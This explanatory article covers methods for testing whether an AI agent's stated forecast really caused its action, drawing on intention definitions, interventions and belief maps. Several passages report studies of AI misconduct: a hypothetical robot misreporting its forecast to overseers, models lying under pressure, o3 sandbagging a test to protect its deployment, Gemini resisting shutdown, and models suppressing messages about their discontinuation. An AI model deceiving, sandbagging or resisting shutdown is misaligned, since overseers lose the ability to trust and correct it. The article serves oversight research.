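# Checking whether an AI agent's stated forecast is the one that drove its action

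## Explaining an action by what the agent expects to happen

An outcome-based explanation accounts for an action by the consequences the agent expected from it. For example, a delivery robot might take one corridor and report that "the other one would have made me late." This explanation implies that something inside the robot predicted a late arrival and that this prediction determined its choice. An overseer, meaning the person or system that checks an agent's explanations, has to test both claims and cannot do so by watching the robot drive.

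The input can often explain the same action instead. "I took route A because the floor marking at the entrance to B was red" cites a feature of what the robot saw and contains no claim about the future. Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) compare the two forms in *Explainable robotic systems*. A state-based explanation follows the pattern "I chose action A because of this feature F of the state". A goal-driven explanation compares the actions' chances of success, such as 85% for one and 38% for another. Cruz and colleagues favour the goal-driven form for people without technical training.

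Both forms of explanation can be true of the same action. A red marking may lead the robot to predict a blocked corridor, and that forecast may then lead to its choice. The two explanations conflict when the marking influences the choice other than through the forecast.

### The parts of a learning agent

Much of the research on such explanations comes from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by having it try actions and learn from numerical feedback. An agent here is any system that observes a situation and chooses actions in it. The feedback, called the reward, scores the immediate result of an action. The policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that maps situations to actions. A value is an estimate of the total reward still to come from a situation, or from taking a particular action in it. The value of action *a* in situation *s* is usually written Q(s, a). An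 agent that learns only values can rank route A above route B without representing a blocked door or an arrival time anywhere, because each route's value combines the effects of all such outcomes into one number.

A world model is any part of an agent, or any system used alongside it, that predicts the results of an action. In its common mathematical form, it gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action. Running it forward step by step produces a rollout, a sequence of predicted future states or rewards. Agents built on language models also write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before an answer or action. That text may contain forecasts, but they are only statements that the overseer still has to check.

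The main way to check is through an intervention, which means deliberately changing one part of a system while holding the rest fixed, to see what depends on that part. For example, an experimenter could intervene on the robot's input by repainting the floor marking without changing the corridor, or on its forecast by overwriting a probability in its world model.

### One statement from three robots

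Suppose the robot must deliver a parcel by noon. It takes route A and says that A had a 0.8 chance of getting the parcel there on time, while route B had only a 0.3 chance. Those figures are its stated forecast. Its held forecast is what its world model actually predicts, and a held forecast is operative if it affected which action the robot chose. At least three different robots could take this route and give this explanation.

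In the sincere case, the world model gives B 0.3 and A 0.8, and the robot picks the route with the higher number. In the misreport case, the world model gives B 0.9, and the reported 0.3 comes from somewhere else, perhaps a language module that learned to produce reasons people accept. In the floor-marking case, the world model gives B 0.3, but the policy has learned to turn away from red markings and would have avoided B whatever the forecast.

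Three properties separate these robots. Accuracy is agreement between a forecast and what really happens. Match is agreement between the stated and the held forecast. Use is the causal influence of a forecast on the choice, which a stricter definition spells out by asking what the agent would have done had it expected otherwise. Each can fail while the other two hold:

| Case | World model's figure for B | How often B is really on time | What settled the choice | What fails |
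|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere but mistaken | 0.3 | 0.9 | the forecast | accuracy |
| Misreport | 0.9 | 0.9 | the forecast and the battery cost | match |
| Floor marking | 0.3 | 0.3 | the red marking | use |

The sincere robot can simply be wrong. If delivery logs show that B gets robots there on time nine times in ten, its world model needs repair, but its explanation was a true account of why it acted. (A single late or punctual trip would not settle this. A forecast of 0.3 allows for either.)

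In the misreport case, a robot that expects 0.9 from route B and 0.8 from route A would ordinarily take B, so the example needs a reason for it to take A. Suppose the robot subtracts a penalty for battery use, 0.05 for A and 0.20 for B. Route A then scores 0.75 and route B 0.70, so the robot takes A. The forecast it holds is accurate and affects its choice, since it would have taken B if it had forecast 0.96 for that route. But the robot has given the overseer a false figure, and the overseer knows nothing about the battery penalty.

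The floor-marking case is the hardest to catch. An overseer will find that the world model agrees with both the robot's statement and the logs. The fault appears when someone paints over the red marking, because the robot may then drive into a corridor that its own world model rates at 0.3.

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the behaviour, which a plausible explanation may not do. To be faithful, a stated forecast must match what the agent expected, and the agent must have used that expectation to choose its action, but the forecast doesn't have to be accurate.

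Research on honesty in AI systems has mostly studied the difference between whether a statement matches the agent's belief and whether it is accurate. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) represent an agent's beliefs as its own causal model, which can differ from the real environment. An honest agent reports what that model implies, while a truthful one reports what is true. For example, if B is on time three times in ten, a robot that believes the probability is 0.9 but states 0.3 is accidentally truthful but not honest.

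*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy and honesty separately in language models. It took a model's belief to be its consistent answer to neutral questions, then gave the model a reason to assert something false and compared the assertion with the belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, and the figures for newer ones may differ, but the opposite signs show that testing whether a model's beliefs are accurate cannot replace testing whether its statements match them. Neither measure tests whether a model acts on its beliefs, because the benchmark compares one answer with another and involves no action that a belief could have influenced.

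A stated forecast can also match a held one only if the agent holds a forecast. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes honesty as "operationally undefined" when researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true. Match is likewise undefined for a robot whose only internal quantity is a value, because the robot holds no forecast to compare with the stated one.

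The distinction between holding a forecast and using it predates machine learning. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that explaining an action by the agent's reasons is a kind of causal explanation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he argued this because people have many reasons for acting as they did but act because of only one of them. Similarly, the robot in the floor-marking case has a good reason to avoid B but avoided it for a different reason.

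### Outcome explanations in reinforcement learning

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts explanations of single actions into two main groups. "Feature importance" covers 54 works that identify which parts of the input led to a choice. "Expected outcomes" covers 31 works that justify a choice by its possible future effects. About half of these 31 show the user a future state or the probability of reaching one. Ten show expected reward, usually split into named types such as safety and speed. Five show a sequence of future states and actions, and one shows which later actions the present one makes possible.

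The earliest works predate deep learning. Khan and colleagues in 2009 filled sentence templates with the probability that an action would lead to a given kind of state, and used the fewest sentences that would justify the action. Dodson and colleagues in 2011 explained course recommendations to students, partly by the further courses that a recommended one would qualify them to take. Both started from an explicit decision model, so the forecast in the explanation could come from the same model as the recommendation. This is harder with learned agents, because a network trained to output values or actions need not contain any readable forecast. Later researchers supplied one with hand-drawn causal graphs, "belief maps" of future states learned alongside the values, or an added estimator that predicts the next several rewards.

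*Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) presents one influential design. Its example agent crosses a grid from the bottom left to the top right, past a forest, traps and a monster. A user asks why the agent goes up and then right, instead of right as far as the wall and then up. The agent's course is called the "fact" and the user's alternative the "foil". The method answers the user's question in four steps.

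1. It turns the foil into a complete policy. To the agent's learned values Q_t it adds a second set, Q_I, that favours the actions the user named, giving Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a). The bonus fades with distance from the current state, so the simulated agent follows the user's suggestion at first and then drifts back to its learned behaviour.
2. It runs both policies forward from the current state, for a fixed number of steps, through one transition model T. Where T gives several possible next states, the method can take the likeliest at each step.
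3. It translates the two rollouts into terms that a person understands, such as "next to the monster" or "in the forest", with classifiers trained for the purpose.
4. It reports the consequences that appear under the agent's policy and not under the foil, or the differences in both directions.

Running both policies through the same T is better than using two separate models, which could disagree for reasons unrelated to the policies. In a pilot study, 82 people compared pairs of sample explanations of the grid agent and tended to prefer those that covered the whole policy and gave ample information. These preferences are evidence of what people find helpful, but they don't show whether the agent expected the consequences that the explanations described.

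Saulières classifies this method under "counterfactual sequences" rather than "expected outcomes" because it explains a stretch of behaviour, not a single action. His taxonomy groups methods by what they explain and how, so a work can belong to either group without establishing whether the future it displays influenced the agent's choice.

### Forecasts that belong to the explainer

The method of van der Waa and colleagues depends on where the transition function T comes from. If none is available, they suggest training a separate model to learn one. For the delivery robot, an engineer could train T on warehouse logs, simulate a trip down route B, find a cart blocking the way in seven runs out of ten, and have the robot announce a 0.3 chance of arriving on time. This forecast may well be accurate, and it matches T because it was copied from T. But the robot chose its route from Q_t alone,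 and would have chosen the same route if the engineer had never built T.

Cruz and colleagues built an agent in which this separation is explicit. Their learning-based method keeps two tables side by side. The Q-table stores ordinary values, and the agent selects its actions from those. The P-table stores the probability of finishing the task, which the agent updates after every step by the rule

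P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α [φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a)],

where α is the learning rate, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and φ is 1 on completing the task and 0 otherwise. The Q-values drive the policy, and the P-values serve only to explain it. A simulated robot that must cross several rooms to reach a table can thus report its chance of success for each door. Deleting the P-table would not change a single movement. The two tables learn from the same experience and will often rank actions alike, so the reported probability can still be a fair guide to what the robot will do. It is nonetheless a forecast held and not used.

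Their introspection-based method ties the reported probability of success more closely to the robot's choice, because it uses a logarithmic formula to compute the probability from the Q-value that drove the action. However, they chose the formula to fit the curves of the other methods, and the agent does not use the resulting probability in its own calculations.

More recent agents have their own world models, and Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) used one to generate explanations in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*. Their agent trains its policy against a learned model that predicts the next state. They added a reverse model, trained on the same experience in reverse order, which generates a picture of how the world should have looked for the agent to prefer the action the user wanted. In their opening example, the picture reveals that a pallet's colour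 affected a robot's behaviour, which the user had not suspected. In a trial with 70 people, those who saw such pictures were significantly better at working out why an agent had failed at a task. This shows that the pictures contain real information about the policy, but the reverse model is again an addition for the user's benefit, and the trial does not show that the policy used any such picture.

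Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish mathematically between an agent's behaviour, its outcomes (the measurable consequences of that behaviour) and predictions (estimates of those outcomes). A prediction may come from the agent or from an outside observer, and may use information that the agent ignores. The paper uses Shapley values, a method from game theory, to measure how much each observed feature contributes to each of the three. A feature's Shapley value is the average difference it makes over all the orders in which the features could become known.

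In the paper's example, a vehicle follows road signs that show a direction and a distance. It receives −1 for each move and +10 for arriving. At the first junction, the sign points right and reads 10 miles, but left and right lead to the goal by equally long routes, so the total reward from there is 8 either way. The sign's direction therefore explains why the vehicle turns right but doesn't affect the reward. At the second junction, the sign points left and reads 2 miles. A wrong turn there ends the trip, so the direction both explains the turn and affects the reward.

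If a vehicle reads only the arrow, the mileage doesn't affect its behaviour or outcomes, but it still helps an observer predict them. Without seeing the arrow or the mileage, the observer would estimate a total return of 8.5, the average over the two junctions. A reading of 10 miles lowers the estimate to 8. The distance gets half of this drop, a credit of −0.25, because the direction carries the same information. "The goal is far, so I expect a lower return" would be a sound prediction at that junction, but it would have played no part in the vehicle's turn.

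## What it means for a predicted outcome to drive a choice

A forecast drives a choice if the agent would have chosen differently had it expected something else. To test this, an overseer needs to know which expectation to change, how far to change it, and what to conclude if two options are then equally good. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a definition that answers most of these questions. Under this definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if guaranteeing the same outcome from another action would make that other action just as good for the agent. "Intended" here means only that the outcome was a reason for the choice. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them.

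The delivery robot says it took route A because route B would have made it late. The guaranteed-outcome test makes B as punctual as A and checks whether the robot still prefers A. If the robot is now indifferent between the routes, punctuality was its reason. If it still prefers A, punctuality alone does not explain its choice.

An agent can forecast a side effect as accurately as its goal, and the test distinguishes the two. Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would still want the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were certain to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car. Similarly, the robot's world model may predict that route A will leave tyre marks on a freshly mopped floor. The robot could report that forecast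 honestly, but guaranteeing tyre marks on route B as well would not make B more attractive. Means to an end do count as intended. For example, a coffee-fetching robot intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were certain to arrive without it.

### Joint reasons and lucky outcomes

Fixing one outcome at a time can miss reasons that work together. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Alice donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, but no single benefit would persuade her. Suppose each benefit is worth 6 to her and the donation costs 10, so donating leaves her 18 − 10 = 8 better off. If she got the tax deduction whether or not she donated, keeping her money would leave her only 6 better off, so she would still donate. She would stop if any two of the benefits were guaranteed in this way, because keeping her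 money would then leave her 12 better off.

The refined definition therefore allows an overseer to fix several outcomes together. An outcome counts as intended if it belongs to a set that, when fixed, makes the alternative just as good, and no smaller part of that set is enough to do so. This last condition excludes the charity's newsletter, which Alice also receives when she donates, because adding it to two real benefits makes no difference to her choice.

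A similar problem arises when an agent has several reasons that would each be enough alone. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) describes a man who plants a bomb because he wants two people dead. He would plant it for either death alone, so holding one death fixed at a time would suggest that he intended neither. Likewise, a robot that expects both a delay and a collision on route B might still avoid B after an overseer guarantees that it would arrive on time.

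*Why Did My Model Do That?* (Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in the language model Kimi K2.5. The researchers asked the model to improve an email pitching a company to investors, and left a file for it to find showing that the company's main client, in Myanmar, used the product for mass surveillance. The model disclosed its concerns in the email in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling content reduced this to 35%, and the rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several candidate reasons together. Changing the country to Sweden had no effect by itself, but it lowered the rate notably once several other reasons were gone. The model's own justifications were a poor guide to what drove its choice, because it endorsed many motives at once and did not cite the ethical one most often, even though that one had the largest effect.

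The final refinement handles outcomes that happen by luck. Ward and colleagues imagine a spy who sends signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield. Sometimes the signal fails and a submarine enters the minefield by chance, which the spy wanted but did not intentionally cause. The definition therefore also identifies the circumstances in which the agent intended the outcome, and again requires the smallest sufficient set.

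Suppose the robot's world model contains ten equally likely kinds of day. Route A is on time on days 1 to 8 and route B on days 1 to 3, which gives the forecasts of 0.8 and 0.3. To make B as good as A, the overseer has to guarantee that B is on time on days 4 to 8. The robot chose A in order to be on time on those five days, because on days 1 to 3 it would have been on time by either route.

### The subjective and behavioural definitions

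Ward and colleagues state the definition formally in a causal model, which contains the agent's decision, the variables it affects and the agent's utility U, a number for how much the agent values the result. A setting is one way in which the chance factors can turn out. Let π be the agent's policy and π̂ an alternative, and let Y be a set of outcome variables and W the settings in which to fix them. The main condition is

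E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y as under π in W].

The left side is the expected utility of what the agent did. The right side is the expected utility of the alternative if, in the chosen settings, the outcomes in Y took the values that π would have given them. Both Y and W must be minimal. If the model represents the agent's own beliefs, an outcome that meets these conditions is subjectively intended.

An overseer can rarely read beliefs and utilities from a trained network, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural definition. It uses a model of the real environment, M, and treats the agent as a function Γ that gives the policy the agent would adopt in each version of that environment. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if fixing a minimal set that contains it changes the policy:

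Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M, with Y as under π in W).

The two definitions coincide if the agent maximises expected utility under every intervention and chooses π over the alternative only when π has strictly higher utility. Real agents meet the first condition only approximately, at best. The second is needed because "just as good" allows a tie.

### Breaking the tie

Guaranteeing route B's punctuality on days 4 to 8 raises B's score from 0.3 to 0.8, equal to A's. The subjective condition now holds. But a robot that is indifferent between the two routes might keep taking A, perhaps because A comes first in its list, and the overseer would see no change in behaviour.

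A small penalty on A solves this. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make the same point about a variant of the trolley problem, in which a small penalty for pulling the lever makes leaving it alone slightly better instead of equally good. If the overseer subtracts 0.02 from the robot's score for using A, then A scores 0.78 and B scores 0.80, and the robot should switch to B. The overseer should also try the penalty without the guarantee. The robot should then stay on A, which scores 0.78 against 0.3 for B, and this would confirm that the penalty alone does not explain the switch. The floor-marking robot would take A in both trials.

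Promising that B will be punctual every day would also break the tie, but it can give the wrong answer. The misreport robot expected punctuality of 0.9 from B and 0.8 from A, but after battery penalties A scored 0.75 and B scored 0.70. If the overseer makes B certain to be punctual, B scores 0.80 and the robot switches. Yet the robot cannot have chosen A to avoid being late, since it already expected B to be more punctual.

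Ward and colleagues' definition avoids this error because it gives B only the outcomes that A would have had. Assume that B is punctual on every day that A is. Matching B's arrivals to A's then doesn't change B's score, and the robot still chooses A. Matching B's battery use to A's raises B's score to 0.85, so saving battery was the reason for choosing A. The robot's forecast for B still affected its choice, but "B would have made me late" is a stronger claim, that the robot chose A because of the difference in punctuality.

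### The earlier definition, and the choice of comparison

Ward and colleagues based their definition of intention on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, which has two steps. First, an agent intends to affect a variable if the variable belongs to a minimal set such that, if every variable in the set were fixed at the value the action would give it, some alternative action would be at least as good. Second, the agent intends to bring about a particular value of that variable if the action could produce that value and no other value it could produce has higher expected utility.

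Ward and colleagues object to the second step because the agent may be unable to influence the best possible outcome. Their example is a recommender system that chooses content to keep a person watching. The system gets its highest reward when the person falls asleep with the app running, though its recommendations don't affect whether this happens. Under the earlier definition, the system intends the viewing that occurs when the person falls asleep, but not the viewing that its recommendations produce. Under the new definition, it intends only the viewing that its recommendations produce.

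Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also showed that whether an agent intended an outcome depends on which alternatives its action is compared with. In one of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, when he could have taken another that paid the same and pleased his parents. Compared with having no job, he intended both to earn the money and to impress her, but compared with the other job, he intended only to impress her. Likewise, delivering the parcel was the robot's reason for taking route A instead of staying at its dock, and delivering it on time was its reason for taking A instead of B. Since the robot's explanation names route B, the overseer should test that explanation by comparing A with B.

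### Mistaken beliefs and old habits

Both papers discuss a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he did not know who the pedestrian was.

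An overseer can misjudge the robot for the same reason. Suppose the overseer tells it that Corridor 7, which is another name for route B, will be clear all morning. If the robot's map does not connect the two names, this message will not change its forecast for B, and it will keep taking A even if that forecast fully determined its choice.

Habits are harder to classify. A robot may first learn to avoid route B by planning with a world model, and then train a faster policy to copy its plans. After that, it takes route A without consulting the model. "B would have made me late" may correctly describe how the preference arose, but it is a false explanation of today's choice. If the overseer guarantees that B will be on time, the robot still takes A, so the test correctly shows that the forecast isn't driving today's choice. The overseer has to run the test before the robot learns from new trips,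 because enough punctual trips along B may change the habit. That change would show that past results shape the policy, but not that a forecast guides each choice.

A legal account of intention gives a less clear answer here. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) uses the view of Duff, a philosopher of law, that someone intends a result if they want it, believe that the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The paper notes that this requires no planning, but that an agent without a model does not know whether its action can bring about the result. Duff's alternative test is whether the agent, when it acts, would count the action as a failure if the result did not occur. A habitual robot does earn less reward for arriving late, but its policy need not represent lateness when it turns towards A.

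Ward and colleagues applied their behavioural definition to a trained agent in CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When other researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still went to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A second agent, trained with coins in varied places, changed course, and Ward and colleagues conclude that it intended to get the coin. They did not check every minimal set of outcomes, because they consider this infeasible in practice, so the first result leaves open whether the coin was one of several joint reasons.

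### From a change in behaviour to a reason

Suppose the overseer guarantees that B will be on time, adds the small charge to A, and sees the robot switch to B. The overseer needs four premises to conclude that the forecast of a late arrival drove the original choice.

1. The guarantee changed B's punctuality and nothing else that mattered to the choice. If the workers who cleared the corridor also painted over the red marking, the floor-marking robot would switch too.
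2. The robot registered the guarantee, so that its own forecast for B rose.
3. The higher forecast caused the switch. A robot that chooses partly at random may switch without any reason, so the overseer has to compare rates over many runs.
4. The robot had the same goals, and understood the task in the same way, with and without the guarantee.

Even if all four hold, the switch does not confirm the stated figure. A robot that had forecast 0.5 for B would also have switched, and finding the figure would require changing the probability in steps. A failure to switch is also ambiguous, because the robot may have had a second sufficient reason for its original choice, the guarantee may never have reached its world model, or it may have reached the world model without affecting the action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports evidence of this last possibility in a grid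 world described in text, where the agent could hold relevant information that did not affect its choice of action.

The main objection is to the fourth premise, and Ward and colleagues illustrate it with GPT-4, then a leading language model. Their first demonstrations fit the definition. When a user described a possible heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, the model told the user to get emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin, so it had apparently intended the user to get help. In another, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It dropped hints until the user said the word, but kept going if the user said "apple" instead. The apple version is a useful control, since it shows that the model did not stop hinting merely because the user had named a fruit.

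Ward and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to translate a text about a dangerous subject, and it did. When the user added that they already knew about the subject, and named it, the model refused. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user about the subject, because it refused once the user already knew about it. Ward and colleagues offer two other readings. The model may not have recognised the subject until the user named it, much as Louis did not recognise his uncle. Or it may have recognised the subject all along, but given more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful once the user mentioned it explicitly. On either reading, besides guaranteeing the outcome, the added sentence changed what the model recognised or how it weighed harm against helpfulness.

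The objection is especially serious for language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that observers can usually assume that an animal has drives such as feeding and fleeing, and so infer its beliefs from its actions. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, and a new sentence in the prompt could change either. Different combinations of goals and beliefs can explain the same action.

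The banana demonstration is also limited because the researchers supplied the goal. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that behaviour organised around an objective in the prompt can be explained without assuming the model has an objective of its own. This limit matters little for checking a stated forecast, because a robot that aims to be punctual only because it was told to can still take A in order to be punctual. But it is a serious problem for an overseer who wants to infer a lasting motive from the same test.

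### Later tests on language models

Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, turned the demonstrations into multiple-choice tests. For example, a user with a headache asks for advice, and the model may suggest a painkiller. In the altered version, the user has already taken one, and the model passes if it chooses a different helpful option. Larger models scored higher, and the best, including GPT-4 and Claude Opus, were close to perfect. No model consistently intended unethical means to a goal, such as spreading rumours about a superior to get their job. However, the helpfulness score partly measures competence, because a model has to understand that a second painkiller would be pointless. The paper links the low scores of small models to weak reasoning.

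Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute ran a much larger experiment on 23 models, with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 among the most capable (*Propensity Inference*, 2026). They built 11 scenarios in which a model could act against its users' wishes, for instance by suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing it. Over more than 600,000 runs, they independently varied 12 features of the scenarios, including whether the unwanted action would achieve its purpose. Making an action useless resembles guaranteeing that the alternative would produce the same outcome, since either change removes the action's advantage. If the models had acted mainly for the outcome, they should have misbehaved much less when the action was useless.

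The effect was small, which Järviniemi and colleagues take as some evidence that consequences influenced the misbehaviour less than the more conspicuous parts of the story did. They add that they do not know whether the models believed what they were meant to about the action's usefulness. The cues about usefulness were also subtler than those about conflicting goals, which often ran to several paragraphs. The second premise is therefore in doubt. The fourth is also in doubt because, in three Claude 4.5 models, changing whether the action would work changed how often the models' output mentioned that they might be in a test, by about as much as conflicts and threats did.

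Other researchers have looked for misunderstandings behind apparently motivated behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined a scenario in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down, as if to avoid that outcome. The model's reasoning suggested that it was trying to finish its task, and it stopped resisting when the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority. That fits a misunderstanding, but a model with a weak preference for staying on might also obey a clear instruction, so the change does not rule out self-preservation.

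*Model Incrimination*, the conference paper that grew out of Singh, Kroiz and colleagues' work, recommends reading the chain of thought for possible reasons and then changing the environment to test them. Editing the chain of thought is a different intervention. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated much of this process with a system that finds unexpected behaviour and explains it by editing the prompt. Making more edits does not in itself establish what each edit changes. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that investigating a poorly designed scenario often reveals the scenario's flaws instead of the model's motives.

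*Why Did My Model Do That?* examines a test on which OpenAI's o3 model deliberately scored badly after reading that a high score would prevent its deployment. The behaviour disappeared when the post's authors removed wording that might have confused the model about what the user wanted, without telling it to do its best. A critic replied in the comments that some combination of edits can probably make any misbehaviour disappear, so its disappearance proves little. The critic had varied the stated consequence of a high score across many versions of the prompt. In many of them, o3 underperformed when a high score threatened its deployment or its knowledge, but not when the consequence was unrelated to either. The authors accepted that these results answered their objection that the deployment wording in the prompt had caused the effect.

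## Recovering predictions from agents that do not store them

To test whether a forecast drove a choice, someone has to change the forecast and see whether the choice changes, but an agent that learns only values may not have a forecast. The delivery robot did learn its values from experience, such as trips on which corridor B was clear or blocked.

When an agent does not store predictions, a forecast could come from a second learning process that records events while the agent trains, from a prediction that engineers build into the calculation of the agent's values, or from an observer who infers probabilities from the agent's choices. Researchers have tried all three. The resulting forecasts differ in how closely they match the agent's values and in whether changing the forecast would change the action.

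### Two futures with the same value

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that nobody can work out from a value which future the agent predicted. In their example, an agent moves up or down twice. The first move earns nothing, and the second earns 2 if it matches the first and 1 if it doesn't.

A fully trained agent values both first moves at 2, because it will make the better second move after either of them. The value of the starting position is therefore also 2. That value is consistent with the agent going up twice or down twice, so it does not show which of them the agent expects. Yau and colleagues state as a theorem that if a decision problem has more than one optimal policy, this ambiguity makes it impossible to interpret the agent's expectations after training. In their conclusion, they make the stronger claim to have proved that no after-the-fact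 method could generate explanations of what the agent expects.

The example establishes less than that, because it concerns someone who reads a single number, and the agent's full table of values holds more information. In the upper position, the table gives 2 for another move up and 1 for a move down, so an overseer who knows the layout can predict that an agent that has gone up will go up again. Only the first move is in doubt, and the overseer can watch the agent make it. The theorem's wording also covers harmless ties. For example, a robot may be indifferent between two buttons that open the same door, but it faces the same future whichever it presses.

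However, an overseer may be unable to recover a forecast from values even when no two options tie. Suppose corridor B is either clear, which makes the trip worth 1, or blocked, which makes it worth 0. An overseer who knows these figures can deduce from a value of 0.3 that the corridor was clear on about three trips in ten. But if the corridor could also contain a slow cart, which makes the trip worth 0.5, a value of 0.3 could mean a 30% chance of a clear corridor and a 70% chance of a blocked one, or a 60% chance of a cart and a 40% chance of a blocked corridor. The overseer can't tell which, because one equation can't determine two unknown probabilities. This problem is a better justification than Yau and colleagues' theorem for their practical advice, which is to collect the missing information while the agent learns.

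### Keeping a record during training

Their method adds a second table, the belief map H, to an agent that learns by Q-learning. This standard algorithm adjusts a value after each step by the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a\*) − Q(s, a)],

where r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, a\* is the action with the highest value there, α is the learning rate and γ is a discount that gives later rewards less weight. For each situation and action, the belief map stores a whole array of numbers: how often the agent can expect to meet every other combination of situation and action afterwards, with the same discount. Its rule has the same form:

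H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a\*) − H(s, a)].

Here 1(s, a) is an array with a 1 for the current situation and action and a 0 everywhere else. The Q-learning rule adds up rewards, and the belief-map rule adds up visits.

If R lists the reward for every combination, multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding the results should give the value:

H(s, a) · R = Q(s, a).

Yau and colleagues call a map that satisfies this condition consistent. They prove that the condition holds throughout training if both tables start at zero and each reward depends only on the current situation and action. Both sides start at zero, and each update moves them by the same fraction α towards targets that agree, so they stay equal.

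Suppose a clear trip along route B is worth 10 to the robot and a blocked one is worth −2, with no discount. After many trips, the belief map for entering B shows 0.3 expected visits to "clear" and 0.7 to "blocked", so the value of entering B is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−2) = 1.6. On the next trip the corridor is clear, and the learning rate is 0.1. The map's entry for "clear" rises to 0.37 and the entry for "blocked" falls to 0.63. The value moves a tenth of the way from 1.6 to 10, reaching 2.44. The updated map gives the same value, since 0.37 × 10 + 0.63 × (−2) = 2.44.

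Consistency alone does not prove that a map is right. A false map with 0.16 visits to "clear" and none to "blocked" would also give 1.6, and the entry for any event with no reward could be any number without changing the product. The reason to trust the learned map is that every trip that changed the value also changed the map in the same proportion.

This history makes the map more informative than a simulation in some cases, as Yau and colleagues show with blackjack. A player in this card game takes cards, or "hits", to get close to 21, and loses by going over. They trained one agent well and another on a small, fixed collection of past games. For a hand where the player's cards add up to 7 and the dealer shows a 5, they compared each agent's belief map for hitting with a forward simulation of the kind that van der Waa and colleagues use, which plays out the policy and records where it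 leads. The poorly trained agent's map gave too much weight to going over 21, which explained why this agent stopped taking cards early. A simulation would have shown what was likely to happen in the game, but not this mistaken expectation, which the agent had formed from its few games and which matched its values.

In another test, an agent drove a taxi around a grid to collect and deliver a passenger. The maps for its best and second-best actions showed two different routes of equal value, so the ambiguity in the two-move example also occurs in a trained agent. A map records everything the agent expects, including side effects, though Yau and colleagues describe what the maps show as the agent's intentions. The delivery robot's map could include tyre marks on the floor as well as an arrival on time.

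The guarantee of consistency does not extend to deep Q-learning, which replaces the tables with neural networks. Yau and colleagues explain that networks start with random weights, so the two sides of the equation are unequal before training. Starting them equal would probably not be enough, because adjusting a network's weights, unlike changing one entry of a table, changes its output for many situations at once, and the value network and the map network would change in different ways. The deep versions still worked fairly well in the experiments. In the taxi problem, their contrasts between actions were fuzzier than those from the tables but showed similar intentions. Even so, Yau and colleagues warn that a wrong map could lead people to attribute a false intention to an agent and to "correct" it in a harmful way.

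### Match without use

Suppose the robot's explanations come from its belief map, so that it reports a 0.3 chance of a clear corridor. With tables, this report matches the expectation contained in the robot's value for B. But the robot chooses its route by comparing Q-values, so the map plays no part in the choice, just as the P-table that Cruz and colleagues gave their agent played none. If an overseer changes the map's 0.3 to 0.9, the value of B remains 1.6 and the robot takes the same route.

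The robot's past trips influenced both the map and the choice. We can therefore use the map to explain how the preference arose, as we could for the habitual robot, but not to show that a forecast guided today's choice.

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar arrangement with neural networks. It trains an "influence predictor" for each source of reward, such as a goal or a dangerous object, on the same experience as the agent. The predictors do not guide the agent's actions. In Crafter, a survival game in which the agent had to gather materials and dig for a diamond, the predictors' combined values differed from the agent's own by an average of 3.13%. That average covers nine runs of the same trained agent on the same map, with different starting points.

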